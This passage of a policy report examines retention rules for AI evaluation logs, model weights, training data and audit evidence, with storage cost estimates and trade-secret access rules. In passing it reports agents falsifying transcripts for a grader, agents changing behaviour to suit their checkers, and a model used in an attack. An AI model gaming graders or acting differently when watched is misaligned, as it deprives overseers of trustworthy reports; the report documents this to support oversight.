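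OpenAI has made a looser promise about one model. When the company removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would keep the weights on a special hard drive to give to historians one day. He did not say how long it would keep them or whether it would do the same for later models. According to METR, OpenAI also preserved the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but it did so after an incident, not under a standing policy.

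Publishing a model's weights also helps preserve them, since anyone can keep a copy. An auditor can run the model years later without the developer's help if someone has kept a copy and can show it is the original, which a published fingerprint would be enough to prove. The developer's test logs and training data usually remain private, so an auditor could measure what the model does now but not check what the company claimed at release.

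### The example model under today's rules

The model in the earlier example went on sale in June 2027 with a safety report, and its developer withdrew it in June 2029. The table below applies the AI rules to that model. It assumes that the developer signed the EU Code, sold the model in Europe from the same day, redacted part of its safety report, and stopped its own use of the model on withdrawal. It also assumes that the developer launched a hiring tool based on the model in January 2028, and that the model had a serious incident in January 2029, which the developer documented that month.

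| Rule | What the developer must keep | Retention clock and period | Earliest deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk logs | Automatic logs of the hiring tool | At least 6 months, counted here from each log's creation | July 2028 for a log from January 2028 |
| California, New York and Illinois | Text redacted from published documents | 5 years, start not specified; counted here from publication | June 2032 |
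| EU Code, incidents | Documentation of the serious incident | 5 years from the incident or its documentation, whichever is later | January 2034 |
| Illinois, audits | Unredacted audit report | 5 years from the end of deployment, if only this model counts | June 2034 |
| New York, repealed duty | Information on safety tests and results | 5 years from the end of deployment | June 2034, if the duty had survived |
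| EU Code, model documentation | Every version of the documentation | 10 years from release | June 2037 |
| EU Code, safety records | Descriptions of the architecture, evaluations and safeguards | 10 years from release | June 2037 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk documents | Technical and quality documents for the hiring tool | 10 years from the tool's launch | January 2038 |
| Anthropic's commitment, if this developer had made it | Model weights | Until the company ceases to exist | No fixed date |

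The longest legal retention periods are comparable to those for research data, but they apply only to descriptions. When the last request for the evaluation logs arrives in May 2034, no rule in force would have required the company to keep them. New York's repealed duty would have required it to keep at least the information needed to repeat the tests until a month after that request.

Several records on the auditor's list have no retention period. These include full evaluation transcripts, with failed and discarded runs, and the versions of the grader and scaffold used. The training corpus, its filter code and the list of what the filters removed also have no retention period. Nor do transcripts from a company's internal use of its agents, where Anthropic found some of its incidents, or checkpoints that a company has not promised to preserve.

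Deleting the refusal logs in 2028 would therefore have been lawful in all three states, and compatible with the EU Code as long as the company kept a detailed description of the test and the samples in its report. The AI Office could use that description to learn how the company ran the test. An auditor in Illinois would have no right to the logs, because they would no longer exist, and might not know about the European description.

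### Penalties that leave out missing records

Even the existing retention duties are hard to enforce in the United States. SB 53 has a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only for a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The penalty does not cover failing to keep unredacted information. New York's amended law has the same gap. So does the engrossed Illinois bill (the text one chamber sent to the other), whose penalty clause covers a missing audit but not a missing record.

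New York's original act avoided this gap. It allowed the attorney general to seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of any transparency duty, including the duty to keep test records, and up to $30 million for later violations. The amendment reduced these limits to $1 million and $3 million and restricted the penalties to the narrower list.

A developer can close the gap voluntarily. Kodama and Chen point out that the commitments in a developer's framework are legally binding under SB 53. If a developer promised in its framework, rather than just in a blog post, to keep every evaluation log for five years after withdrawing a model, deleting the logs early would be a punishable violation.

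Companies have little reason to take on this risk, however, and a lawyer might well advise against it. A company could change its framework later, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Still, an outsider can see whether a framework includes the promise, and a customer or investor could ask a company to add it.

A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of one year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, with revenue just above $500 million. A company worried about what its logs contain might find that cheap. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for failing to supply requested documents. That power took effect in August 2026, and the July amendment expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according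 to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### What could replace a funder's leverage?

Most frontier developers do not depend on grants, so a retention rule needs another way to make them comply. Different records need different approaches, because a company's incentives change between training a model, releasing it and dealing with an accident.

Access to public computing is the closest equivalent to a grant. SB 53 calls for a plan to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster, if the legislature provides funding. New York's RAISE Act exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing for research. Operators of such clusters could require users to deposit a data manifest and a final checkpoint before granting them more computing time. This would suit universities and start-ups, including those not covered by the state laws.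 It would have little effect on frontier developers, which can build or rent their own data centres.

Drug regulation is a stronger model for evaluation logs. Drug companies keep trial records partly because regulators can inspect them and refuse or suspend a medicine's approval. In 2015 the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending around 700 forms and strengths of medicines because inspectors had found manipulated heart recordings in trials by GVK Biosciences, an Indian research company. The agency could no longer rely on the data behind their approval, though it had no evidence that the medicines were harmful or ineffective. Medicines with enough supporting data from elsewhere could stay on the market.

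A similar system for AI would require a company to produce its logs before release, when it most wants a favourable decision. But neither the United States nor the EU requires official approval before a company releases a frontier model. Latham & Watkins reports that a presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Compulsory approval would require officials to decide which models are safe enough to sell, a much bigger step than making companies keep their files. It would also not cover models that a company uses only internally.

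An ordinary statute is therefore the best fit for evaluation logs. Legislators could start from New York's repealed text, which already set a sensible retention period and covered internal use. They would need to require companies to keep full transcripts, including those of discarded runs, and make missing records a violation. The obstacle is political, since New York's lawmakers have just agreed to drop such a duty. Enforcement would also depend on inspections, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has quietly deleted its logs.

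For **audit evidence**, financial auditing is a better precedent than drug approval. In 2001, as regulators began to investigate the energy company Enron, staff at its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, destroyed papers about it. Managers had reminded them to follow the firm's document policy, which called for discarding papers it no longer needed. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Rules under the act require auditors of listed companies to keep their working papers, including any that contradict the final conclusion, for seven years after an audit, and wilful violation is a crime.

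The duty falls on the auditor, who has less to hide than the company under audit. It also covers the discarded drafts and disagreements that research data rules usually leave out. Illinois could adopt a similar rule, but it would first have to make companies let auditors keep material. As a compromise, the auditor's working papers could stay in a locked archive on the company's premises while the auditor keeps a digital fingerprint of each file. Such a rule would preserve only what an auditor had examined, so it could not replace the developer's own duty to keep its logs.

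**Model weights** are better suited to a condition on market access. A company can prove at release that it has archived a checkpoint by giving a regulator the file's fingerprint and showing that it matches the model on sale. The EU already has some of the necessary powers. The AI Office can evaluate models, and the Commission can require companies to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Requiring companies to keep the checkpoint would make these powers more useful, since the AI Office can't evaluate a model that no longer exists. Once a company stops selling a model, the threat of withdrawal no longer gives it a reason to keep the checkpoint, so fines would have to provide one.

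The EU is also the best placed to require a record of **training data**. Its documentation duty already covers the sources of the data and how the company selected them, and the AI Office can request this information under threat of a fine. A future version of the Code could replace the general description with a data manifest that includes dates and fingerprints. This would be a smaller change than creating a new duty in an American state. The manifest would not preserve the training corpus itself, and keeping the corpus raises problems of volume and deletion law that no enforcement method can solve.

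Government purchasing is the quickest way to protect records of a model in use, because an agency can add a clause to its next contract without waiting for legislation. US federal contractors already have to keep many records for three years after final payment. A similar clause for AI could cover the transcripts of agents working for the agency, the system prompts, and the exact model version in use on each date. The company could refuse the contract, and the clause would not cover its other customers. Government contracts can also weaken retention, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body. A contract that required early deletion could therefore override SB 53's five-year duty.

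Insurers could require similar records from companies that have no government contracts. An insurer that covers accidents caused by an AI agent has to find out what happened before it pays a claim, so it could make complete logs a condition of the policy. A company that lost its logs would then lose its cover, even if no regulator had found a violation. This works best for incident records, where the amount at stake may be much larger than a $1 million penalty.

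But none of the AI laws described here requires a frontier developer to buy insurance, and the largest companies may be able to pay for accidents themselves. An insurer's incentives also change after an accident. Beforehand, it wants good logs so that it can judge the risk. Once a victim sues, it may have to pay if the logs show that its client was at fault, so it would be better off without them. If insurers required developers to keep records, a law would therefore still have to ban deleting them after an accident.

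## How much would have to be stored, and what could be discarded?

Most of the records an auditor needs are small by the standards of a company that trains frontier models. The text of a training corpus, a million test transcripts and a model's final weights would fit on fewer than ten 20-terabyte hard drives. Volume is a serious objection to a ban on deleting records only for video, customer traffic and the by-products of training, such as the hundreds of checkpoints that engineers save.

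### Sizes and prices

A text token takes up about 4 bytes, so a training corpus of 40 trillion tokens fills about 160 terabytes (TB). That is a realistic corpus size for a large model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens for the first stage of training its V4-Pro model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A million test transcripts of a million tokens each would fill only 4 TB.

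At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up 2 TB. A checkpoint from which engineers can resume training also contains the state of the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights at each step. For each weight, this state typically includes a more precise copy and two running averages of recent adjustments. These three values take up 4 bytes each, which adds 12 TB and brings the total to 14 TB. The total depends on the optimiser. DeepSeek used Muon, which needs only one running average, for most of V4-Pro's weights, so a full checkpoint of that model's 1.6 trillion parameters would take up about 16 TB instead of 22 TB.

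The remaining sizes in the table are deliberately generous assumptions. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts practice tasks and a program rewards its successes, produces a billion attempts of 100,000 tokens each. Each attempt also leaves a 1-gigabyte copy of the computer environment the model worked in. The company's staff use 100 billion tokens a day and its customers use 100 trillion. The raw web crawl takes up 10 petabytes (PB, or 1,000 TB each), and there are 100 million hours of video at a gigabyte an hour.

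The prices are also assumptions: $20 per terabyte per month for standard storage, which returns a file immediately, and $1 for archive storage, which can take hours to return one. Large cloud companies have long charged roughly these rates.

| Record | Size | Standard storage, per year | Archive storage, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 2 TB | $480 | $24 |
| A million test transcripts | 4 TB | $960 | $48 |
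| One full checkpoint | 14 TB | $3,400 | $170 |
| Text corpus | 160 TB | $38,000 | $1,900 |
| Two years of staff's use of agents | 292 TB | $70,000 | $3,500 |
| Reinforcement-learning transcripts | 400 TB | $96,000 | $4,800 |
| Raw web crawl | 10 PB | $2.4 million | $120,000 |
| A thousand full checkpoints | 14 PB | $3.4 million | $168,000 |
| Video | 100 PB | $24 million | $1.2 million |
| Two years of customer traffic | 292 PB | $70 million | $3.5 million |
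| Copies of practice environments | 1,000 PB | $240 million | $12 million |

Keeping everything in the first six rows in standard storage would cost about $210,000 a year, or 0.04 percent of the computing cost of training the model if that was $500 million. Storing the practice environments alone would cost almost half as much each year as the training run did. A company could therefore be right to tell legislators that its records would fill an exabyte (1,000 PB), even if very little of that was evidence an auditor had asked for.

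Storage costs more relative to training when a model is cheaper to train. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its parameters at a time and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its training would have required about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That would cost about $13.5 million on processors that perform 400 trillion operations a second and rent for $2 an hour. Storing a thousand full checkpoints of V4-Pro would cost $3.8 million a year at the standard rate, more than a quarter of the training cost, or about $190,000 a year at the archive rate.

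These prices leave out second copies, retrieval fees, staff and the cost of reading the records, which can be far higher than the cost of keeping them. Analysing the 1,300 transcripts METR studied at OpenAI took about $400,000 in computing credits. If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, they filled about 26 gigabytes and would cost $6 a year to store. The University of Liverpool's *Preserving your research data* also warns its researchers that important files are hard to find among clutter. A good register would help an AI developer find them more than deleting files would.

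### What the Large Hadron Collider throws away

Physicists face a much worse storage problem at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a proton collider near Geneva. Bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second inside ATLAS, one of its detectors, and recording each crossing takes about 1.3 megabytes, according to BBC Science Focus' *CERN's trigger system*. Storing every record would take about 52 TB a second, which would match the 160 TB text corpus in about three seconds.

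A filter called a trigger examines the crossings as they happen, keeps about 1,000 a second, or one in 40,000, and permanently discards the rest. Physicists set the selection criteria in advance and document them, so anyone who later analyses the data can work out what kinds of collision are missing. They also record some crossings at random, whether or not they meet the criteria, to measure what the filter misses.

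The collider's experiments still keep about 90 PB of data a year, according to CERN, the laboratory that runs it. That is more than six times the size of the thousand checkpoints. CERN stores the data mainly on magnetic tape and keeps moving them to newer technology. Any long retention period for AI records would also involve the cost of such moves. Harris reports on CERN's website that the total has now passed an exabyte. *Milestone at the Large Hadron Collider*, published by heise online, reports that the first half took 12 years to collect and the second came entirely from the run that began in 2022.

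The collider is a good precedent for publishing the selection rule before the data arrive, but a poor one for discarding test logs. CERN discards crossings because it has no way to store them all, whereas a developer can keep a million transcripts for less than $1,000 a year. Physicists can also expect more collisions of the same kind, but an agent's attack on a real company may happen only once, and a filter designed before the attack may not recognise it. Agents can also change their behaviour to suit the system that checks them, as OpenAI's agents did when they falsified transcripts for a grader.

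A random sample has a different weakness: it misses rare events. If a company kept a random 0.1 percent of its customer sessions, it would have a 99 percent chance of losing all evidence of a fault that appeared in ten sessions. If the fault appeared in 10,000 sessions, the sample would contain about ten examples. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to measure common problems in customer traffic, but a bad way to keep evaluation logs. A 1 percent sample would have had a one in a hundred chance of preserving the transcript of Anthropic's January incident.

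CMS, another LHC experiment, has a better method for data it can't keep in full. Its trigger works in two stages, and CMS now keeps a reduced record of many of the crossings that pass the first stage but fail the second. The physicist Strassler says this practice, called scouting, began as a bold experiment and expanded after the reduced data turned out to be good enough for research. An AI company could do the same with customer sessions by keeping the time, the model version, the tools used and the outside addresses contacted. Investigators could then search for web addresses, as Anthropic did in its old logs, but they could not tell from these records why the model had contacted an address.

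### When a recipe can replace the data

The MRC lets researchers delete intermediate data (data a computer produces on the way from raw measurements to results) if they can reliably reproduce it from the raw data, metadata and software they have kept.

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token, fit this rule well because anyone with the checkpoint and the transcript can recompute them by running the same text through the model again. They are useful to researchers who study how models work, but a model with 60 layers, each producing 7,000 numbers of 2 bytes, generates 840 kilobytes of activations per token, about 210,000 times the size of the text. Activations for the million test transcripts would take up 840 PB.

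Whether recomputed activations match the originals exactly depends on the software and hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) ran identical tokens through models on Nvidia processors and found the computation repeatable, except where the software added numbers in no fixed order. The results could still change with the batch size, which is the number of requests the processor handled together. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) found that results also change with the number of processors that share the model. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a repeat run matched exactly at only 30 percent of positions, and the software's official setting for repeatable results did not help. Disabling the one component responsible made every position match without slowing the model. A company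 that plans to recompute activations therefore has to keep the software versions, batch size and hardware layout with each transcript.

The recipe is a poor substitute for the transcripts. An agent's transcript depends on what websites and other programs returned at the time, and a new run won't receive the same replies. Generating a trillion tokens again would also cost about $1 million, assuming a price of $1 per million tokens, while storing the originals in the archive would cost $48 a year.

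The MRC also accepts that the original outputs of a failed experiment may not be worth keeping, provided that researchers document the decision. It distinguishes an experiment that failed from one that worked and gave a negative result. An AI company could easily abuse this distinction by labelling an embarrassing test run a technical failure. Since the transcripts take up so little space, a rule can require companies to keep them all.

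For a training corpus, the filtered text is a better record to keep than the raw data the MRC prefers. A biologist can regenerate a cleaned dataset from stored measurements, but an AI developer would have to keep 10 PB of raw web pages to regenerate 160 TB of text. The filtered text is also better evidence, because the model trained on it. If the developer discards the raw crawl, however, auditors can't check whether the filters removed the right pages, so the developer should keep a list of the removed pages and a random sample of their contents.

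### Could a list of web addresses replace the corpus?

Some MRC researchers analyse data inside a secure facility and never hold a copy. They can instead keep a permanent identifier for the dataset, or the criteria that produced it, such as the patients' age range and the years covered. This works because the facility keeps the underlying records.

Nobody does that for the web as a whole. Pages change or vanish, and sites start blocking the programs that copy them. If one page in twenty changes or disappears each year, a list of addresses would recover about 77 percent of the original pages after five years. Pages from which a site had removed harmful or illegal material would be among the least likely to be recovered, so the losses would not be random. The MRC's rule works for a licensed dataset if the supplier agrees to keep the exact version for the whole retention period. It also works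 for a fixed snapshot in a public web archive, as long as the archive survives and does not remove pages.

*Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) uses a digital fingerprint to identify a corpus whose source has no version number. The fingerprint covers the training, validation and test data together with the build manifest, which records how the data were split. Anyone who rebuilds the corpus can use the fingerprint to confirm that it is the same. This works only if the source material is still available, because the fingerprint can't be used to recover missing pages.

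A corpus of 40 trillion tokens might contain 40 billion documents, and a manifest with a 200-byte entry for each would take up only 8 TB. But an auditor looking for paraphrased test questions would still need the text of the documents.

### Could a company retrain the model instead of keeping it?

A company that keeps the corpus, the code and the random seeds (the numbers that start each random process in training) still has reason to keep its checkpoints rather than treat them as intermediate data. Recreating a checkpoint from those materials would be too expensive, and until recently it would usually have been unreliable too.

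Two training runs with the same data and seeds can produce different models because computers round the results of their arithmetic. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding a millionth to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million. In single precision, a common number format, the answer is zero because the computer rounds away the millionth in the first step. If it subtracts 100 million from 100 million first and then adds the millionth, the answer is a millionth. In training, thousands of processors add up their contributions in whatever order they finish, and the small differences this causes carry over into the next step.

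*Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) measured the effect in small language models. In stable runs, repeats of the same configuration with the same seeds differed in prediction error by up to about 0.02 nats, which is equivalent to a change of about 2 percent in the probability a model gives to the right token. For some unstable configurations, the rounding differences alone could determine whether training stalled. An auditor investigating one strange behaviour needs the model that showed it, because a repeat run might not behave the same way even if its average error is similar.

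Engineers can force the processors to add in a fixed order, but this slows them somewhat. Qiang and colleagues report that in a widely used program for attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to each other, a fixed order slows one stage of training by up to 37.9 percent. By rearranging the work, they made the repeatable version of that stage up to 1.28 times faster. They also describe exactly repeatable training as increasingly standard in industry. DeepSeek built repeatable software for all of V4's training and reports minimal loss of speed. It lists debugging among the benefits, since engineers can find the cause of a fault more easily if they can repeat it exactly.

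Making a finished model's outputs repeatable also slows it down less than it used to. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical outputs from 1,000 runs of a small model, but lost about 61.5 percent of its processing speed. Another team reduced the loss to about 34 percent and extended the method to reinforcement learning. By November 2026, *Detent* (2026) had reached nearly normal speed by preventing the mix of requests from affecting which calculation routine the software chooses. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* concludes that exact repetition of large models is a "tractable engineering problem", and the later results support this.

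Repeating a training run exactly still requires the whole training corpus, the same software and probably the same type of processor, which may be hard to find after ten years. Engineers also intervene during training, for instance by going back to an earlier checkpoint after a fault, and anyone repeating the run would have to do the same at the same steps. Above all, the company would have to pay for the training again. By the estimate above, that would be about $13.5 million for V4-Pro, compared with $38 a year to archive its weights.

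The MRC's only test is whether researchers can reproduce the data reliably. UKRI's 2025 draft is a better guide here because it also includes the relative cost of regenerating the data. The University of Manchester's *Selecting and preserving data* similarly has researchers consider how much money, time and resources they would need to collect the data again. Under either the UKRI or the Manchester test, a company should keep its final weights however repeatable its training becomes.

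### Thinning out the checkpoints

The case for keeping all thousand checkpoints from a training run is weaker. If the company keeps every fiftieth one in full, with its optimiser state, those 20 checkpoints take up 280 TB. If training is exactly repeatable, engineers can regenerate any of the others by starting from the last kept checkpoint before it and repeating, on average, about 2.5 percent of the run.

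For a $500 million run, recreating a deleted checkpoint would cost about $12.5 million, whereas archiving the other 980 checkpoints for ten years would cost about $1.6 million. Deletion therefore saves money only if the chance that an auditor will need one of the missing checkpoints is less than about 13 percent. It probably is, since auditors could use the nearest surviving checkpoint to answer most questions about when a behaviour emerged. Deletion also leaves fewer copies of the weights that could be stolen. A more cautious company could delete only the optimiser states and keep the weights, which would take up 2 PB and cost $24,000 a year to archive.

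A rule should require a checkpoint at the end of every training stage, in addition to evenly spaced ones, because a model changes most in character between stages. DeepSeek first trained V4 on general text, then trained separate expert models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, and finally trained a single model to imitate them all. An auditor who traced a fault to the coding expert would need that model's weights, so the rule should also cover models that the company trained only to teach another model.

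### Who decides what to delete?

In its draft, UKRI accepts that keeping everything may be neither affordable nor environmentally sustainable, so it lets researchers assess their data and dispose of some, provided that a record of the deletion remains. This works for university research because the person assessing the data usually gains little from destroying it, but a company may gain a lot, since anything it keeps could become evidence in a lawsuit. Universities face a milder form of this pressure, and Liverpool reminds its researchers that stored data can be subject to freedom of information requests. An AI company should assess its records by category before the run begins, when nobody knows which files will be embarrassing. It would file its retention schedule with the outside depositary, and later changes would apply only to new records. A hold on deletion after an incident would override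 the schedule.

The deletion record should also contain more than UKRI asks for, including the line of the schedule that allowed the deletion, the person who approved it, and the fingerprint of every deleted file. If engineers later regenerate a deleted checkpoint, the auditor can compare its fingerprint with the recorded one. A match will prove that they have rebuilt the same checkpoint, and a mismatch will show that the run was less repeatable than the company had assumed.

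### A worked schedule

The schedule below applies these rules to the example model, which customers used from June 2027 to June 2029. It assumes that the company released ten versions of the model and used 10,000 different practice environments.

| Treatment | Record | Space needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep in full | Test transcripts, including failed and discarded runs, with graders and scaffolds | 4 TB | Storage is cheap, and a sample would miss rare incidents |
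| Keep in full | Weights of all ten versions, with their system prompts and software | 20 TB | Retraining costs millions and may not produce the same model |
| Keep in full | Text corpus for every stage, with its manifest and filter code | 168 TB | Web pages change, and a manifest can't reveal paraphrases |
| Keep in full | Transcripts of staff's use of agents | 292 TB | Some known incidents came from internal use |
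| Keep in full | Reinforcement-learning transcripts | 400 TB | They show which behaviour the training rewarded |
| Keep in full | 20 checkpoints with optimiser state, including the end of each stage | 280 TB | Engineers can regenerate the others from these |
| Keep a sample | 1 percent of the raw web crawl | 100 TB | Auditors can estimate what the filters wrongly removed |
| Keep a sample | 0.1 percent of customer sessions, with a short record of every session | 584 TB | The sample shows common faults, and the short records help to find rare ones |
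| Keep a fingerprint and manifest | Video, with the text of its speech and one small image per minute | 125 TB | The full files are too large, and the reduced record is searchable |
| Keep a fingerprint and manifest | Practice environments, with one copy of each starting version | 10 TB | The starting version and the transcript show most of what the agent changed |
| Delete with a deletion record | The other 980 checkpoints, activations and duplicate copies of the corpus | Under 1 TB | The company can regenerate them |

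The records come to about 2 petabytes, compared with 1.4 exabytes for everything in the earlier table. Keeping one copy in standard storage and another in an archive would cost the company about $500,000 a year. Over ten years that is $5 million, or 1 percent of the assumed cost of training.

Keeping every test transcript, even from runs that contributed to no published score, follows the practice of social science archives. The UK Data Service's *Preservation decisions* advises researchers to preserve the whole curated collection, even though a publication might use only a few of its variables. For the two sampled categories, the outside depositary should choose the random numbers used to pick the sample. Otherwise a company could redraw the sample until it excluded an awkward page or conversation.

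Some of the assumptions could be wrong by a factor of ten. If staff used agents ten times as much, their transcripts would fill 2.9 PB and more than double the total. The company could still keep them all in archive storage for $35,000 a year, but during an investigation it would have to wait for files and pay to retrieve them.

Video is the weakest part of the schedule. A film's fingerprint changes when a website compresses it again. An auditor could search the speech and the small images for a particular film, but would probably miss a few seconds of harmful footage that fell between two images. A developer that claims to have removed such footage from its training data should keep the full video from the sources most likely to contain it, or accept that nobody can verify the claim later.

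## Who may see and reuse the records, and how are trade secrets protected?

A developer that followed this schedule would hold about 2 petabytes of records, many of which it would not want a competitor to read. Research funders expect data to be open by default and make researchers justify each exception. A frontier developer would instead keep most records closed, but it could borrow the rules that funders wrote for their exceptions.

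### Open by default, closed with reasons

UKRI's October 2026 policy is that data should be "as open as possible, and as closed as necessary". Under the 2025 draft, researchers would share the data behind a finding by the day they publish the finding, and remaining data within two years of the end of funding. Each dataset would carry a licence stating how others may reuse it, preferably an open one such as Creative Commons. The licence could restrict reuse only for a valid reason.

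Researchers may also keep data to themselves for a while so that they have the first chance to publish. Under UKRI's current principles, the length of this period depends on the discipline and the council. Under the draft, researchers set out the details in their data management plan and weigh the delay against the public interest in release. A description of the data must still be published in the meantime.

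Some data can never be public. Under the UKRI draft, researchers should consider controlled access to such data, for example in a trusted research environment, which is a secure facility where approved people analyse data.

Under the EPSRC framework published by UKRI, the public description of restricted data states the conditions for access, such as a "legally enforceable" non-disclosure agreement. A business that wants the data therefore knows in advance what it has to sign, and the university cannot as easily raise a new objection after receiving the request.

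Under the UKRI draft, data that a company provides to a project it co-funds may need to stay restricted. The draft has no equivalent sentence for what the project produces, but it allows delays and restrictions to protect intellectual property if researchers keep them to a minimum. In October 2026 UKRI was still writing guidance on how its intellectual property and open research expectations fit together.

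Almost everything a frontier developer holds would count as a commercial partner's data, but the developer could still publish an entry for each closed record. The entry for the refusal test might read: "Logs of 40,000 conversations, June 2027, closed because they contain working methods of getting past the safeguards, open to auditors who sign a non-disclosure agreement." This would let auditors know that the logs exist and how to ask for them, while revealing very little to competitors.

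### What the American trade-secret exclusion covers

In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of physicians sought the data behind a federally funded diabetes study. The US Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) did not cover the data because the agency had never obtained them, although it could have.

The Congressional Research Service's *Public Access to Data from Federally Funded Research* traces the change in this position to a dispute in the 1990s over Harvard's "Six Cities" study, which had linked particulate air pollution to health. As the Environmental Protection Agency was tightening its air quality standards, industry groups asked to review the study's data, but the researchers refused, citing confidentiality agreements with the participants. Congress responded with the Shelby Amendment, a rider to a 1998 spending law. The amendment opened "all data produced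 under an award" to FOIA requests.

When the White House budget office wrote the rule in 1999, it limited this duty to data behind published findings that the government had used in an action with the force of law. The rule excluded personal and confidential business information. Senator Shelby called the result narrow but a good first step. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service found little sign that people were using the rule.

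The current text, in the eCFR, has the same structure. If someone files a FOIA request and the agency asks for the "research data", the grant recipient must provide them. The section's definition of research data excludes trade secrets and commercial information. This exclusion limits what a recipient must hand over in response to a FOIA request, but it does not permit the recipient to destroy anything. A separate retention rule sets how long records must be kept. It covers "all" award records and has no exception for secrets. The access section also gives the government a right to obtain "the data produced under a Federal award", and that paragraph does not repeat the trade-secret exclusion.

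An AI law could easily lose this distinction by copying the definition. If it required developers to keep "research data" in the American sense, a company could argue that it may delete its corpus, weights and logs because they are trade secrets and therefore not research data. The clause on retention should list the records to be kept, without exceptions, and any protection for trade secrets should go in the clause on access.

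*Forsham* also affects where an inspection should take place. Once a federal agency takes a copy of a company's log, the copy can become an agency record that outsiders may request. FOIA exempts trade secrets, but the company has to trust officials and judges to apply the exemption correctly. If inspectors read the log on the company's premises and leave it there, the public has nothing new to request. Developers would probably prefer that, but it only works if the company must still keep the log after the inspectors leave.

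### Is secrecy a reason to delete?

Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it, such as keeping it in a locked archive. Companies keep their most valuable secrets for decades, so secrecy alone can't be a reason to destroy a record. It is a reason only when the company can't control who opens the archive, because a thief breaks in or a court orders it open.

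The Six Cities dispute ended with controlled access to the data. The Health Effects Institute, which the Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund jointly, appointed an independent team and gave it the confidential data. The reanalysis, which the institute published in 2000, confirmed the main results. Industry did not receive the participants' records, and the researchers could no longer be accused of hiding a mistake.

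Twenty years later, a similar claim of confidentiality ended very differently. On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of 96,032 hospital patients with COVID-19, which reported that those given hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, were more likely to die. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the study's four authors. Within days the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of its international trial. Other researchers noticed oddities, including more deaths in Australia than the country had officially recorded at the time, and asked to see the data.

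Desai's three co-authors commissioned an independent audit. Surgisphere refused to give the auditors the full dataset, its contracts with hospitals or its own audit report, saying this would breach client agreements and confidentiality requirements. The auditors could not do their work, and on 4 June the three co-authors retracted the paper. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper based on Surgisphere's data the same day. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that the database existed as described.

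A retention rule alone would not have helped, since Surgisphere never admitted to having lost anything. The auditors lacked a right of access that the company's contracts could not override. AI developers also have contracts with data suppliers and business customers, and could raise the same objection in good faith. A sensible remedy in the UKRI draft is to discuss all expected sharing with the data's owner as early as possible. For a developer, this would mean putting a clause in each contract that allows auditors to read the material under a non-disclosure agreement. A developer that signed a contract without this clause should not be able to cite the contract later to keep auditors out.

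*The Lancet* changed its rules that September. More than one author must now have accessed and verified the data, and in partnerships with companies, one of them must be from the academic team. A system card could likewise name someone outside the company who had seen the logs behind its main claims.

### Redactions and evaluators inside the companies

The state laws already require developers to keep the full text of anything they redact from a published document. METR's agreements with AI companies also let METR tell readers about redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of its August report and other internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the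 redacted information.

How useful this right is depends on what the company redacts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and in the review of the August report it publicly disagreed with the company and found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold. But readers have to trust much of METR's reasoning without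 being able to check it.

Redactions that protect trade secrets could expire, as scientists' exclusive use of their data does. Information that would help a rival in 2026 may be common knowledge by 2029. Each of these redactions could carry a date on which the company must either restore the text or give a fresh reason for withholding it. Redactions that protect people from dangerous information, such as a working method of attack, would need no such date. The company would have to keep the full report and the evidence behind it until the date arrived, so that it could restore the text.

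Since October 2026, some outside evaluators have worked inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

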